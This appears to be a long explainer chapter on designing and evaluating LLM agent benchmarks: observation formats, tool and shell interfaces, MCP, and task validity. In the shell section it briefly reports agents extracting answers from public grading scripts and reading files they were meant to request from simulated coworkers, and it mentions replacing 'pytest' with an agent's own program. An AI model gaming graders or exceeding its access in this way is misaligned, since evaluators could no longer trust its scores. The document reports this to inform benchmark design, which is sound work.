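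According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), each observation in BrowserGym, the Gym-style toolkit for web agents, includes the page's structure, its accessibility tree and a screenshot. The agent's developer decides which of these to use and how to turn them into text. Every element has an identifier that is the same in the structure and the tree, a bounding box in pixels, and a visibility value from 0 to 1. A harness can use these to draw its own marks on the screenshot. The observation also lists the open tabs and includes any error message from the last action. For example, if an agent tries to click Google's search button while a menu of suggestions covers it, the click fails and the next observation includes the reason. Even an agent that reads only the tree can therefore find out about the obstruction.

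In BrowserGym, the agent formats its own observations, so two agents on the same task may see quite different things. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test across desktops, phones and websites, fixes the format instead. It also supports trees, but its main results use only screenshots because they are available on every platform.

### Shown earlier, gone now

Suppose the harness in the code-repair episode keeps only the three latest observations in the prompt. The environment returned the failure report, and the trajectory still contains it, but three commands later it is no longer in the model's prompt.

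An agent can lack a fact because the harness left it out of the context or because the environment has not shown it. In the first case, the fact was in an earlier observation $o_k$ but is missing from the context $c_t$ that the harness builds at turn $t$. In the second, the fact is in none of the observations so far, sometimes by design, as in some tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The agent's mistake may look the same in both cases, but a larger context can fix only the first. Anyone with a full log can tell the cases apart by searching for the fact in the observations and then in the exact prompt for the turn where the agent went wrong. If the fact appears in both, the model had it and failed to use it.

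Harnesses drop information in different ways. Xie and colleagues gave the model the last three observations and actions, and cut from the beginning if the input was still too long. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) kept only the newest observation and the model's own earlier responses, so a fact from an old page remains available only if the model wrote it down. FocusAgent, one of the systems that Bai and colleagues survey, selects the lines of the accessibility tree that seem relevant and caps the result at 2,000 tokens. It often removes more than 80% of the tree. If it wrongly discards a line, the part of the agent that chooses actions never receives that line, even though the environment supplied it.

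Showing an agent its earlier observations adds many tokens and doesn't always help. When Enomoto and colleagues added the nine previous observations, GPT-5.1's input grew from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens per step and its success rate rose from 55.8% to 58.8%. Adding only the changes between consecutive observations gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens per step. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the history in four visual tasks, including a maze and a sliding-block puzzle. Performance generally improved up to about four turns and fell when the models received the whole history, although the pattern differed between tasks.

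Old observations go out of date. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 122 text-adventure games and replayed their commands against the true state of each game. It counts "stale references" as one type of error, in which the agent tries to use something that an earlier observation mentioned but that no longer exists, such as food it has already eaten. In these cases the agent has too much history, or at least fails to notice which parts are still true.

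### How much the format changes scores

The original *OSWorld* paper compared four kinds of input on 369 desktop tasks. These are success rates in per cent for two of its models:

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 11.36 | 4.81 |
| Screenshot | 5.03 | 5.40 |
| Screenshot and tree | 11.21 | 5.10 |
| Marks | 4.59 | 7.79 |

GPT-4o solved more than twice as many tasks with the tree as with a screenshot, while Gemini did best with marks. The agent acted through mouse coordinates in all of the first three rows, so the action format can't explain the difference between GPT-4o's two results. But the tree included each element's position, so the model could copy it instead of estimating it from the screenshot.

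Those scores are now out of date, and working from screenshots alone is plainly no longer the handicap it was. Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to work best in the long run, since they need no special support from the software. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree, compared with 72.36% for people unfamiliar with the software in the 2024 paper. The two tests differ slightly, because the *OSWorld* team corrected faulty tasks in July 2025 and the step limit rose from 15 to 100.

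Newer models continue to differ in which format suits them. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, built 2,910 short tasks around single parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders, and ran them in one harness with three formats. The tree condition included a screenshot as well. Success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Tree | Marks | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
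| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |

With the tree, GPT-5 mini uses web pages about as well as GPT-5.4, but with only screenshots it scores 35 points lower. Testing only with the tree would miss this gap. The best format for GPT-5.4 also depends on how cluttered the page is. It scored 4.5 points higher with the screenshot alone on uncluttered pages, and 9.7 points higher with the tree on moderately cluttered ones.

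This comparison changes how the agent acts as well as what it sees. With the tree or the marks, the agent picks an element by its number, but with the plain screenshot it has to give coordinates. GPT-5 mini may have identified the right button but given the wrong coordinates. The 34-point drop combines the effects of both changes, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Enomoto and colleagues found that stronger models benefited from the long HTML, while weaker ones mostly did worse with it. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort improved from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with HTML, mainly on tasks about filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. The small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. The models' errors may explain the difference. With HTML, the small model named nonexistent elements much more often. The stronger models less often clicked on elements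 covered by others, probably because the HTML in this experiment included `z-index` values. In the lamp order, a stronger model could use these values to work out that it has to close the cookie notice first.

### GlyphBench: one game in three formats

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) changed what the agent saw while keeping the actions the same. Most of their 362 tasks are small games, but this experiment used the full version of Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights, and descends through nine floors. At any moment the player sees a window of 9 rows by 11 columns.

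The first format was the game's ordinary picture. The second was Craftax's own text output, which lists all 99 cells by their distance from the player. Three of its lines for the opening position are:

```
0, -1: tree
0, 0: grass
4, 0: water
```

The first number counts cells to the right and the second counts cells downwards, so there is a tree directly above the player. The third format was a grid with one character per cell. These are three of its nine rows for the same position:

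```
·S·♣·····≈S
·S♣♣·♣···≈S
S····↑···≈≈
```

In the legend, the arrow is the player, facing up, ♣ is a tree, ≈ is water, S is stone, and a dot is grass or path. The layout shows the tree above the player and the water four cells to the right. A model given the list has to assemble the same map from 99 separate coordinates.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned a mean of 11.4% of the maximum reward of 226 points with the character grid (about 26 points), 3.7% with the picture (about 8) and 0.3% with the game's own text (less than 1). The two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, also had their highest means with the grid. Anyone who had tested Sol only with the game's own text would have concluded that it could hardly play.

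Each of these means comes from only five episodes, so its 95% interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side, which is wide when episodes vary a lot. The formats were tested on the same five starting worlds, but if two formats were equally good, the grid would still win in all five one time in 32. The agreement across three models makes luck a less likely explanation, but the exact size of the gap remains uncertain.

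The three formats also don't contain the same facts. The text that accompanies the grid gives the player's absolute row and column, while the original text gives only relative positions. This could matter a good deal, because the harness in the experiment stored landmarks by row and column. The grid contains less in other respects, since it uses one symbol for both grass and path, and a creature's symbol replaces the ground beneath it. The result may therefore reflect differences in information as well as layout.

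That harness, Guided Memory, keeps a scratchpad of plans and landmarks, gives advice for the current floor and makes separate calls to the model to update its notes. A simpler one, Basic, supplies the instructions and the conversation so far. With the character grid and high reasoning effort, Terra scored higher with Guided Memory than with Basic, Sol scored slightly higher, and Luna scored lower. As Sol's reasoning effort increased, its score levelled off near 11% with Basic but kept rising with Guided Memory, to 15.8% at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single episode with the grid, Guided Memory and maximum effort. The comparison of formats used only Guided Memory at high effort, so it is unknown whether the original text would do as badly with Basic.

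The advantage of character grids is less consistent elsewhere. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested them with five models on four games from BALROG, an older collection. The mean score rose in 12 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain was Astra's on the dungeon game MiniHack, from 65% to 85%, even though the original format already included a map made of characters. Character grids also worked better than prose in Agentick, another collection of game tasks. In *VisGym*, GPT-5 often succeeded three to four times as frequently when Wang and colleagues replaced pictures with characters. But every model did much better with the picture in a matchstick-equation puzzle, probably because the digits were distorted when drawn with characters.

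### Testing whether the format is to blame

A low score may therefore mean that the agent can't do the task, or that it couldn't understand the situation from what it was shown. To separate the two, a tester can change the format of the observations while keeping the facts in them, the model, the harness, the actions and the starting states the same. If the score rises, the original format accounted for at least part of the failure.

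Enomoto and colleagues came close to this ideal in a side experiment. They gave models the same tasks on the same web pages, showing the structure of the HTML once with its usual tags and once with indentation. Switching to indentation lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 56.7% to 48.2%, gpt-oss-120b's from 38.8% to 26.7%, and gpt-oss-20b's from 27.6% to 14.8%.

If the score stays low in both formats, the cause is less certain, because the model may read both badly. Cui and colleagues try to avoid this problem with text adventures, which people wrote to be read as prose and played by typing short phrases. They argue that these games contain no code or special notation for a model to misread. In their main tests, the best agents earned less than 25% of the available points on the human-written games within 100 steps. That is better evidence of a real weakness than Sol's 0.3% in Craftax, although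 the agent must still build its own map of the rooms from the prose.

A simpler check is to stop the episode and ask the model about the current state, such as what is directly above the player or which element covers the button. Wrong answers suggest that it is misreading the observation. If the answers are right but the next action is still poor, a new observation format is unlikely to help much.

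## Actions and tools: what the agent can do

CartPole has two actions, and no Atari game needs more than 18, because the joystick has nine positions and one button. With a fixed list like this, the designer knows that every action is legal and can work out what each one does. Even an agent that picks actions at random can play, though badly.

A language-model agent usually acts by writing text. The 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard can form about $6 \times 10^{197}$ different command lines of 100 characters, far more than the $3 \times 10^{150}$ action sequences in a full-length CartPole episode. Nearly all of these command lines are gibberish, so an agent that typed at random would get little except error messages. Text actions can also fail in new ways, since the harness may be unable to read the action, the computer may reject it, or it may run and do something the agent didn't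 intend.

### One job in five formats

Suppose the spreadsheet `orders.csv` contains the lamp order from the last section, and the agent has to rename the column `qty` to `quantity`:

```
item,qty,price
desk lamp,2,30
```

With listed commands, the agent picks an entry from a menu, so it can make a wrong choice but not an invalid one. No finite menu contains every name a column might get, so the designer has to add an entry for this job or offer very small moves, such as typing single letters. With small moves, the job takes 12 steps: go right one cell, clear it, enter eight letters, confirm and save.

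A function call names a tool and fills in its inputs, each of which has a type such as text or number:

```json
{"name": "rename_column",
 "arguments": {"file": "orders.csv", "old": "qty", "new": "quantity"}}
```

The tool call takes one step, and software can check that all the inputs are present and have the right type before it runs. The check doesn't catch a wrong value, such as `Qty` for a column named `qty`, so the tool itself has to report that no such column exists. If the agent also needs to sort the table and there is no tool for sorting, it can't do so.

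A free shell command can use any program on the machine:

```
sed -i '1s/qty/quantity/' orders.csv
```

This command replaces the first "qty" on line 1, again in one step. Its errors are often silent. If the header is `Qty`, the command changes nothing, prints nothing and reports success. If an earlier column is called `qty_returned`, the command renames that column instead.

The agent can also write a short program as its action, here in Python with pandas, a library for handling tables:

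```python
import pandas as pd
t = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
t = t.rename(columns={"qty": "quantity"})
t.to_csv("orders.csv", index=False)
```

A program can store results, test conditions and repeat operations within one step. If it crashes, Python reports the line and the reason. But when renaming columns, pandas ignores a name it can't find unless the programmer asks for an error, and rewriting the file can change other data by accident, such as turning the product code 007 into 7.

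With mouse and keyboard, the agent does what a person would do in a spreadsheet program:

```
click(212, 187)     # the cell with "qty"
type("quantity")
press("enter")
press("ctrl+s")
press("enter")      # confirm the file format
```

That makes five actions, often with a new screenshot after each. This format works with any program that has a window, which is why *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) could put 200 applications behind one Gymnasium-style interface. It is also the format most like a joystick, because the agent can legally click any of the 2,073,600 points on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. A click one cell too far left overwrites `item` without an error message.

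The formats differ more when the agent has to make the same change in forty files:

| Format | Steps for one file | Steps for forty files |
|---|---|---|
| Menu with single letters | 12 | at least 480 |
| Function call | 1 | 40 |
| Shell command | 1 | 1 |
| Python program | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 5 | at least 200 |

This saving is a large part of the case that *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes for programs as actions. The paper compares its approach, CodeAct, with JSON calls and with plain text in a set format, using the same tools for all three. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, 12 of 17 models did best or tied for best with Python. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% with Python in an average of 5.5 turns, against 52.4% with JSON in 7.6 turns. On tasks that needed only one call, it did better with JSON (82.7% against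 76.7%), so its advantage with Python came from combining tools rather than from general ease with the format.

### From tool definition to result

A model can't reliably call a tool without its definition. Many harnesses obtain definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP's format, the renaming tool might look like this:

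```json
{
  "name": "rename_column",
  "title": "Rename a column",
  "description": "Renames one column of a CSV file. Fails if the old name is missing.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": {"type": "string"},
      "old": {"type": "string"},
      "new": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["file", "old", "new"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
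    "properties": {
      "columns": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
    }
  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": false}
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool in calls, and the optional `title` is for people to read. The `description` is the model's main guide to when the tool is useful, so a vague one can cause failures that look like bad judgement. `inputSchema` lists the inputs, their types and which ones the caller must supply. The optional `outputSchema` describes the result in the same way, and here the result is the list of column names after the change.

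The `annotations` are hints about the tool's behaviour. These two indicate that it changes data and doesn't interact with the outside world. If the developer leaves them out, Model Context Protocol software uses cautious defaults, under which the tool may do both. A tool labelled read-only could still delete files, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

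A *server* in MCP is the program that offers the tools, and a *client* is the part of the agent's software that talks to it. First the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the definitions, which the harness puts in the model's context. The model then writes a call like the one for `orders.csv` above. The client wraps it in a request, shown here without the version information that goes with it:

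```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "rename_column",
            "arguments": {"file": "orders.csv",
                          "old": "qty", "new": "quantity"}}}
```

The server runs the function and returns the new column names. The harness adds them to the context as the agent's next observation. If the model left out an input, the observation is an error message instead, and the model can use another step to correct the call.

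The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, which had let a server keep information about a client between requests. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that needs to do this now issues a handle, such as `sheet_81`, and later calls include it as an ordinary input. When the model has to copy the handle itself, a copying mistake can also make the call fail. The specification also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time so that clients can reuse stored prompts. In a test, a fixed order also removes one accidental difference between runs.

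Large tool collections can take up a lot of context before the agent does anything. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) has 108 tasks and 604 tools from 32 applications, with most of the tools coming from MCP servers. If each definition took about 200 tokens, roughly the size of the one above, putting all of them in the context would take about 120,000 tokens.

### Special commands for GPT-4

In 2024 language models used the shell poorly. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that these models were a new kind of user and needed their own interface, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor. Their system kept the shell and added a few commands. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and search commands returned a short summary of up to 50 matches. An `edit` command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If the new code contained a serious error, such as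 wrong indentation, `edit` discarded the change and prompted the model to try again.

They then removed or altered these parts one at a time. The results are for GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| `edit` without the error check | 15.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
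| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |

The editor mattered most. Without it, the agent solved 23 fewer of the 300 tasks and did slightly worse than with a plain shell, so the viewer and search commands helped little without the editor. In a plain shell, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use commands such as `sed`, which print nothing when they succeed. When a command printed nothing, SWE-agent returned the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". Even with the editor, just over half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit, and after one failure the agent went on to make a successful edit only 57.2% of the time.

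Agents did worse when they stepped through search matches one at a time, as in an ordinary text editor, than when they had no search commands at all. They tended to look at every match, which could use up their budget. Tools that suit people may therefore not suit agents. The gap between the summarised search and no search is only seven tasks, which could be chance.

Yang and colleagues also report that SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher than a shell agent, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. The gain is 7 points when both prompts include the example and 9 points when neither does (16.3% for SWE-agent and 7.3% for the shell agent).

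### Does the shell now suffice?

In 2025 members of the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands and gives the model only a shell. SWE-bench uses it to compare models on 500 human-checked tasks, in a comparison called "Bash Only" after the most common shell. Lieret and Jimenez (2026) report in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* that Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% with mini-SWE-agent. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same agent, and two other models above 96%.

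Special commands are evidently no longer necessary for these tasks. We can't tell from the scores whether such commands would still help, because 97% leaves almost no room for improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results rose significantly after an upgrade in February 2026, but the upgrade changed the harness, the environments and the token limits at the same time.

Direct comparisons on other tasks are more informative. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested command-line agents on phone tasks, both with the shell alone and with four added tools. With the added tools, GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model in the comparison, gained 11.8 points in mini-SWE-agent and 14.3 in Terminus 2. No other combination of model and agent framework changed by more than 1.4 points. The tools helped partly because they handled quotation marks, which have a special meaning in the shell and which models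 often mishandled in shell commands.

The largest comparison covers office work. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran two models through TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 174 tasks, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The model, task text and basic prompt stayed the same while the tools changed. These are average scores in per cent, with credit for partly finished tasks:

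| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that call the same functions | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and function calls | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |

Averaged over both models, agents scored 0.6 points lower on the first benchmark and 0.2 points lower on the second when they had the ready-made functions as well as the shell. The 95% intervals include gains of up to about 2 points, so a small benefit remains possible. In another condition, the agents could write their own tools and keep them for later tasks. They reused one text-extraction script 254 times, but their scores didn't measurably improve.

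The shell's lead over function calls was about 25 points on TheAgentCompany, but part of that lead comes from gaps in the function catalogue. The benchmark had no catalogue for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools, and it doesn't cover everything the shell can reach. On APEX-Agents, where they kept the benchmark's own 20 tools, the lead was about 6 points.

The second row of the table is close to a rerun of the CodeAct experiment with newer models, since the programs could act only through the listed functions. The programs used fewer tokens than direct calls, but the average score rose by only 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany and fell by 1.5 on APEX-Agents, a difference compatible with chance. GPT-4 Turbo had gained about 20 points from using Python. Models have improved at direct calls since then, and tasks of this kind may depend less on loops.

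Step counts are also an imperfect way to compare interfaces, because one step can contain several commands. On TheAgentCompany, the median task took 14 function calls or 12.8 shell calls, but a typical shell call contained four commands.

### Several clicks at once

Mouse-and-keyboard agents can similarly save steps by batching, or sending several actions before looking at the screen again. An agent could send the five spreadsheet actions as one batch, but if the first click lands on the wrong cell, the agent types over that cell and saves the file before it sees the mistake.

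*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long desktop tasks, tested two models both ways with a limit of 500 steps:

| | Opus 4.8, single | Opus 4.8, batched | Opus 4.7, single | Opus 4.7, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.5% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| Average partial score | 49.3% | 54.8% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Steps per task | 190.5 | 103 | 318.4 | 160.7 |
| Actions per task | 190.5 | 481.8 | 318.4 | 597.1 |
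| Cost per task | $76.1 | $72.4 | $35.8 | $33.6 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps, while the number of actions rose by 88% for Opus 4.7 and more than doubled for Opus 4.8. Both models completed more tasks with batching, but only about two more for Opus 4.8 and five more for Opus 4.7. A 500-step limit also allows more actions when an agent can take five per step. Epoch AI therefore records the tool setting and the step limit with every *OSWorld 2.0* score. GPT-5.5 always batches its calls, so its 13.0% score should be compared with the batched results.

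Some agents get a shell as well as a mouse and keyboard. On the 184 tasks of *MyPCBench* (2026), adding a shell raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of perfect solutions only from 18.5% to 19.0%. Ma and colleagues gave their harness both on *OSWorld 2.0* and note that the main official baselines typically have only mouse and keyboard. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because agents without a separate shell can still type commands into the desktop's terminal window. According to an analysis of the official runs, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and direct requests to services, and terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions across the models.

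### When the tool does the hard part

Giving an agent a `rename_column` tool defeats a test of whether it can work out how to edit an unfamiliar file. In *AgentGym2*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of agent benchmarks in general, arguing that most supply a set of tools chosen for the task, whereas an agent in real use often has to find out what tools exist.

AgentGym2 has 437 tasks in three groups: 182 in complex tool use, 57 in data analysis and 198 in searching for information. Every agent gets the same 27 general tools for browsing, searching, reading files, interpreting images and sound, and running code, plus access to the whole internet. One task asks for all available annual GDP figures for China, a forecast for 2023 from a statistical model, and the error of that forecast. None of the tools supplies GDP figures, so the agent has to discover the World Bank's online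 data service, learn how to use it and combine it with its own code. If the benchmark provided a ready-made `get_gdp` tool, the task would test only the statistics.

Each model attempted every task three times. GPT-5 succeeded in 46.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 37.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20.7%. The models date from 2025, so these scores are more informative about the benchmark than about current agents.

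To isolate the effect of tool discovery, Xi and colleagues gave two models the tools they would otherwise have had to find. GPT-5's success rate rose from 46.8% to 53.6%, and Gemini's from 26.9% to 33.3%. The comparison is rough because the two conditions can't have covered exactly the same attempts. GPT-5's 46.8% matches 80 successes in 171 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 57 discovery tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 171 gives its second rate, which is 53.57% before rounding.

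Taken at face value, finding the right tools accounts for about seven points, and GPT-5 still fails almost half the time when it is given them. Giving the agents important information directly, instead of making them find it in files full of distractions, had a larger effect than supplying the tools. It raised GPT-5 from 49.6% to 61.7% and Gemini from 18.7% to 33.3%.

AgentGym2's own toolbox also includes a higher-level tool, `browse_url`, which takes a task description and a starting address, carries out a series of clicks and returns the result. When an agent uses it, much of the web navigation happens inside the tool.

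A tester who wants to measure only statistical skill has good reason to supply the `get_gdp` tool, because without it a failed search would look like a statistical error. The score then applies only to agents that already have such a tool.

### Why nobody can list what a shell can do

A call to `rename_column` can only change one name in one file or return an error, so the tool's designer can list everything it may do. No such list is possible for a shell, because the agent can write and run any program that the machine can run. The text of a command also doesn't determine its effect. `python3 fix.py` does whatever `fix.py` contains at that moment, and the agent may have rewritten the file one step earlier. The agent can even replace the commands themselves, for instance by putting its own program called `pytest` where the shell will find it first.

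Reading a program before it runs doesn't always reveal what it will do. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever perform a given action, such as deleting a certain file. A person can usually tell what a short command will do, but nobody can check every case beforehand when an agent writes hundreds of lines of code and downloads other people's software.

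During development, Mak and colleagues found that some agents with a shell extracted answers from the grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository. Others read simulated coworkers' files when they were supposed to ask the coworkers for information. The researchers blocked network access to the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report.

A designer who can't list every action an agent might take can still limit what the machine can reach. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) gives this concern about access as one reason to return to MCP, after a period when a shell seemed to make it unnecessary. He writes that a shell with internet access is risky, while separate tools are easier to audit and control. That advantage depends on what the tools do. AgentGym2 lists 27 tools, but one of them is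 `execute_code`, so the list doesn't specify every action an agent can take.

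## Tasks: instructions, starting states and stopping rules

An agent can use the same tools, such as a shell, to repair a program or wipe a disk, and only the task determines which counts as success. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state, a stopping rule and a grader. CartPole has no instruction, so an agent in training learns from the reward that it should keep the pole up. A language model under test normally sees no reward before the episode ends, so it has to rely on the instruction to know its goal.

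### One task as a folder

Terminal-Bench stores each task as a folder. Its makers got the idea from a benchmark built on GitHub problem reports. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, they recall that once they dropped the requirement that tasks come from GitHub, what remained was an instruction, a container and a test script. A container is in effect a simulated computer that software can build from a recipe and delete afterwards.

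The example task `hello-world` asks the agent to create a file, `hello.txt`, with the text "Hello, world!" in it. According to *Terminal-Bench Task Design*, the folder looks like this, with brief explanations added:

```
hello-world/
├── task.yaml               instruction and time limits
├── Dockerfile              recipe for the container
├── docker-compose.yaml     how to start the container
├── tests/test_outputs.py   checks on the final state
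├── run-tests.sh            script that runs the checks
└── solution.sh             reference solution
```

The Dockerfile fixes the starting state, meaning the operating system, the installed programs and any files the agent will find. The stopping rule is in `task.yaml`, which gives the agent 900 seconds and the tests 180. For a task this small, the check needs only a few lines, for instance:

```python
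from pathlib import Path

def test_hello():
    assert Path("hello.txt").read_text().strip() == "Hello, world!"
```

A reference solution, which shows one way to do the job, can be a single command:

```
echo 'Hello, world!' > hello.txt
```

The harness builds the container, gives the agent the instruction and lets it work. According to Terminal-Bench's documentation, the harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished. The agent therefore can't edit the tests, whereas it could in the code-repair folder.

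Terminal-Bench now uses a slightly different layout, which comes from Harbor, a program for running such tasks. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the instruction has its own file, the settings are in `task.toml`, and the test script writes a number to a reward file. A long task can also have several steps, each with its own instruction and tests. The format puts few limits on a task's content. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks as including compiling software, training models and configuring systems.

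### Passing without the ability, failing with it

A task can have all the right files and still test the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid task as one that an agent can solve if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. A task is therefore invalid if agents without the ability can solve it through a shortcut, or if agents with the ability cannot solve it.

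A well-known example of a shortcut comes from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. Some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. But an agent that returns only empty replies also leaves the ticket unchanged, and τ-bench counted that as a success. This do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

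The original *OSWorld* handles the same situation better. About 8% of its tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes them only by saying that they are infeasible. An agent that called every task infeasible would still pass that 8%.

Other shortcuts come from careless setup. KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics chips, left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In WebArena, by contrast, limits on requests to its websites stopped agents from finishing tasks they might have solved. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven.

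Such defects distort comparisons as well as individual scores. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that every agent passes, $b$ the share that no agent can pass, and $p$ an agent's success rate on the sound tasks. Its score is then

$$\text{score} = f + (1 - f - b)\,p.$$

Suppose defects make 10% of the tasks impossible to pass and another 10% automatic passes. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks then scores exactly 50%, because the errors cancel. An agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 82%, and one that solves 10% scores 18%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. In practice, some agents fail tasks that this calculation treats as automatic passes. GPT-4o scored below the do-nothing agent, so it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing.

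Whether something is a shortcut also depends on the ability being tested. Epoch AI reviewed each task in the original *OSWorld* and found that an agent could do about 15% of them with a terminal alone. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short programs. These tasks are reasonable in a test of general computer use, but if the test is meant to measure how well an agent handles windows and buttons, nearly half of the tasks let it avoid some or all of that work.

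### Checking tasks before release

Two runs catch many of these defects with little effort. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Harbor's built-in "Oracle" agent does the first run by copying the solution folder into the container and executing it. If this run fails, either the task or the solution is broken. The second run would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. It serves the same purpose as the random player in CartPole, which shows how much an agent can score without any skill.

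A working reference solution shows only that someone who already knows the answer can pass. If the tests require a file called `report_final.csv` but the instruction mentions only a report, the task author's solution still passes because the author knows the filename. Someone who has not seen the solution has to try the task to expose such omissions.

For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people independently worked through each task and checked that the instruction was solvable as written. Several strong agents then attempted it, partly to find solutions its author hadn't thought of. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking trial runs for odd patterns. If agents consistently fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut.

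These checks miss many faults. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, every task in that release was reviewed manually and checked with language models to ensure that it was solvable, but Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 28 of the 89 tasks as needing repair. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had limits too tight for a correct solution to finish, and others had instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1%, the largest gain of any agent and model pair that Terminal-Bench (2026) compared.

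XLANG Lab checked the tasks in *OSWorld* in four rounds before releasing it in April 2024, and still received about 300 reports of problems from other institutions. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors even after a major revision.

### When the goal is in words

Some of those errors are in the wording of the instructions. An instruction describes the goal, but the grader checks for one particular version of it. The agent sees only the instruction, so part of its task is to work out which version the task's author wanted.

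Epoch AI gives an example of an ambiguous task, in which the agent has to align the first text box to the right on slide 3 of a presentation, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the "first textbox" is part of a group, so the instruction could also refer to the whole group. One of the two people who reviewed the task considered it hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed the intended reading, which was to align the text in the top box of each group.

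The reviewers found fewer instructions ambiguous when they knew the usual conventions for the kind of work involved. Guessing what an instruction means is therefore a skill that an assistant needs, but it is a different skill from operating the software. Epoch AI infers from the 72% success rate of people in the original study that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks. But people presumably guessed right on some ambiguous tasks, so that limit covers only the tasks that people failed because of ambiguity.

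An agent can't rely on convention to infer a requirement that appears only in the grader. Another *OSWorld* task is to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader also requires the pick-up and return times to be noon, so an agent that chooses 10 a.m. fails even though it followed the instruction.

### Hard or underspecified

A task can be sound even if its request is vague. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a system that generates tasks automatically, requires the request and the environment together to contain enough information to satisfy the grader. Finding, filtering or reconciling that information may be difficult, but the agent must be able to obtain it.

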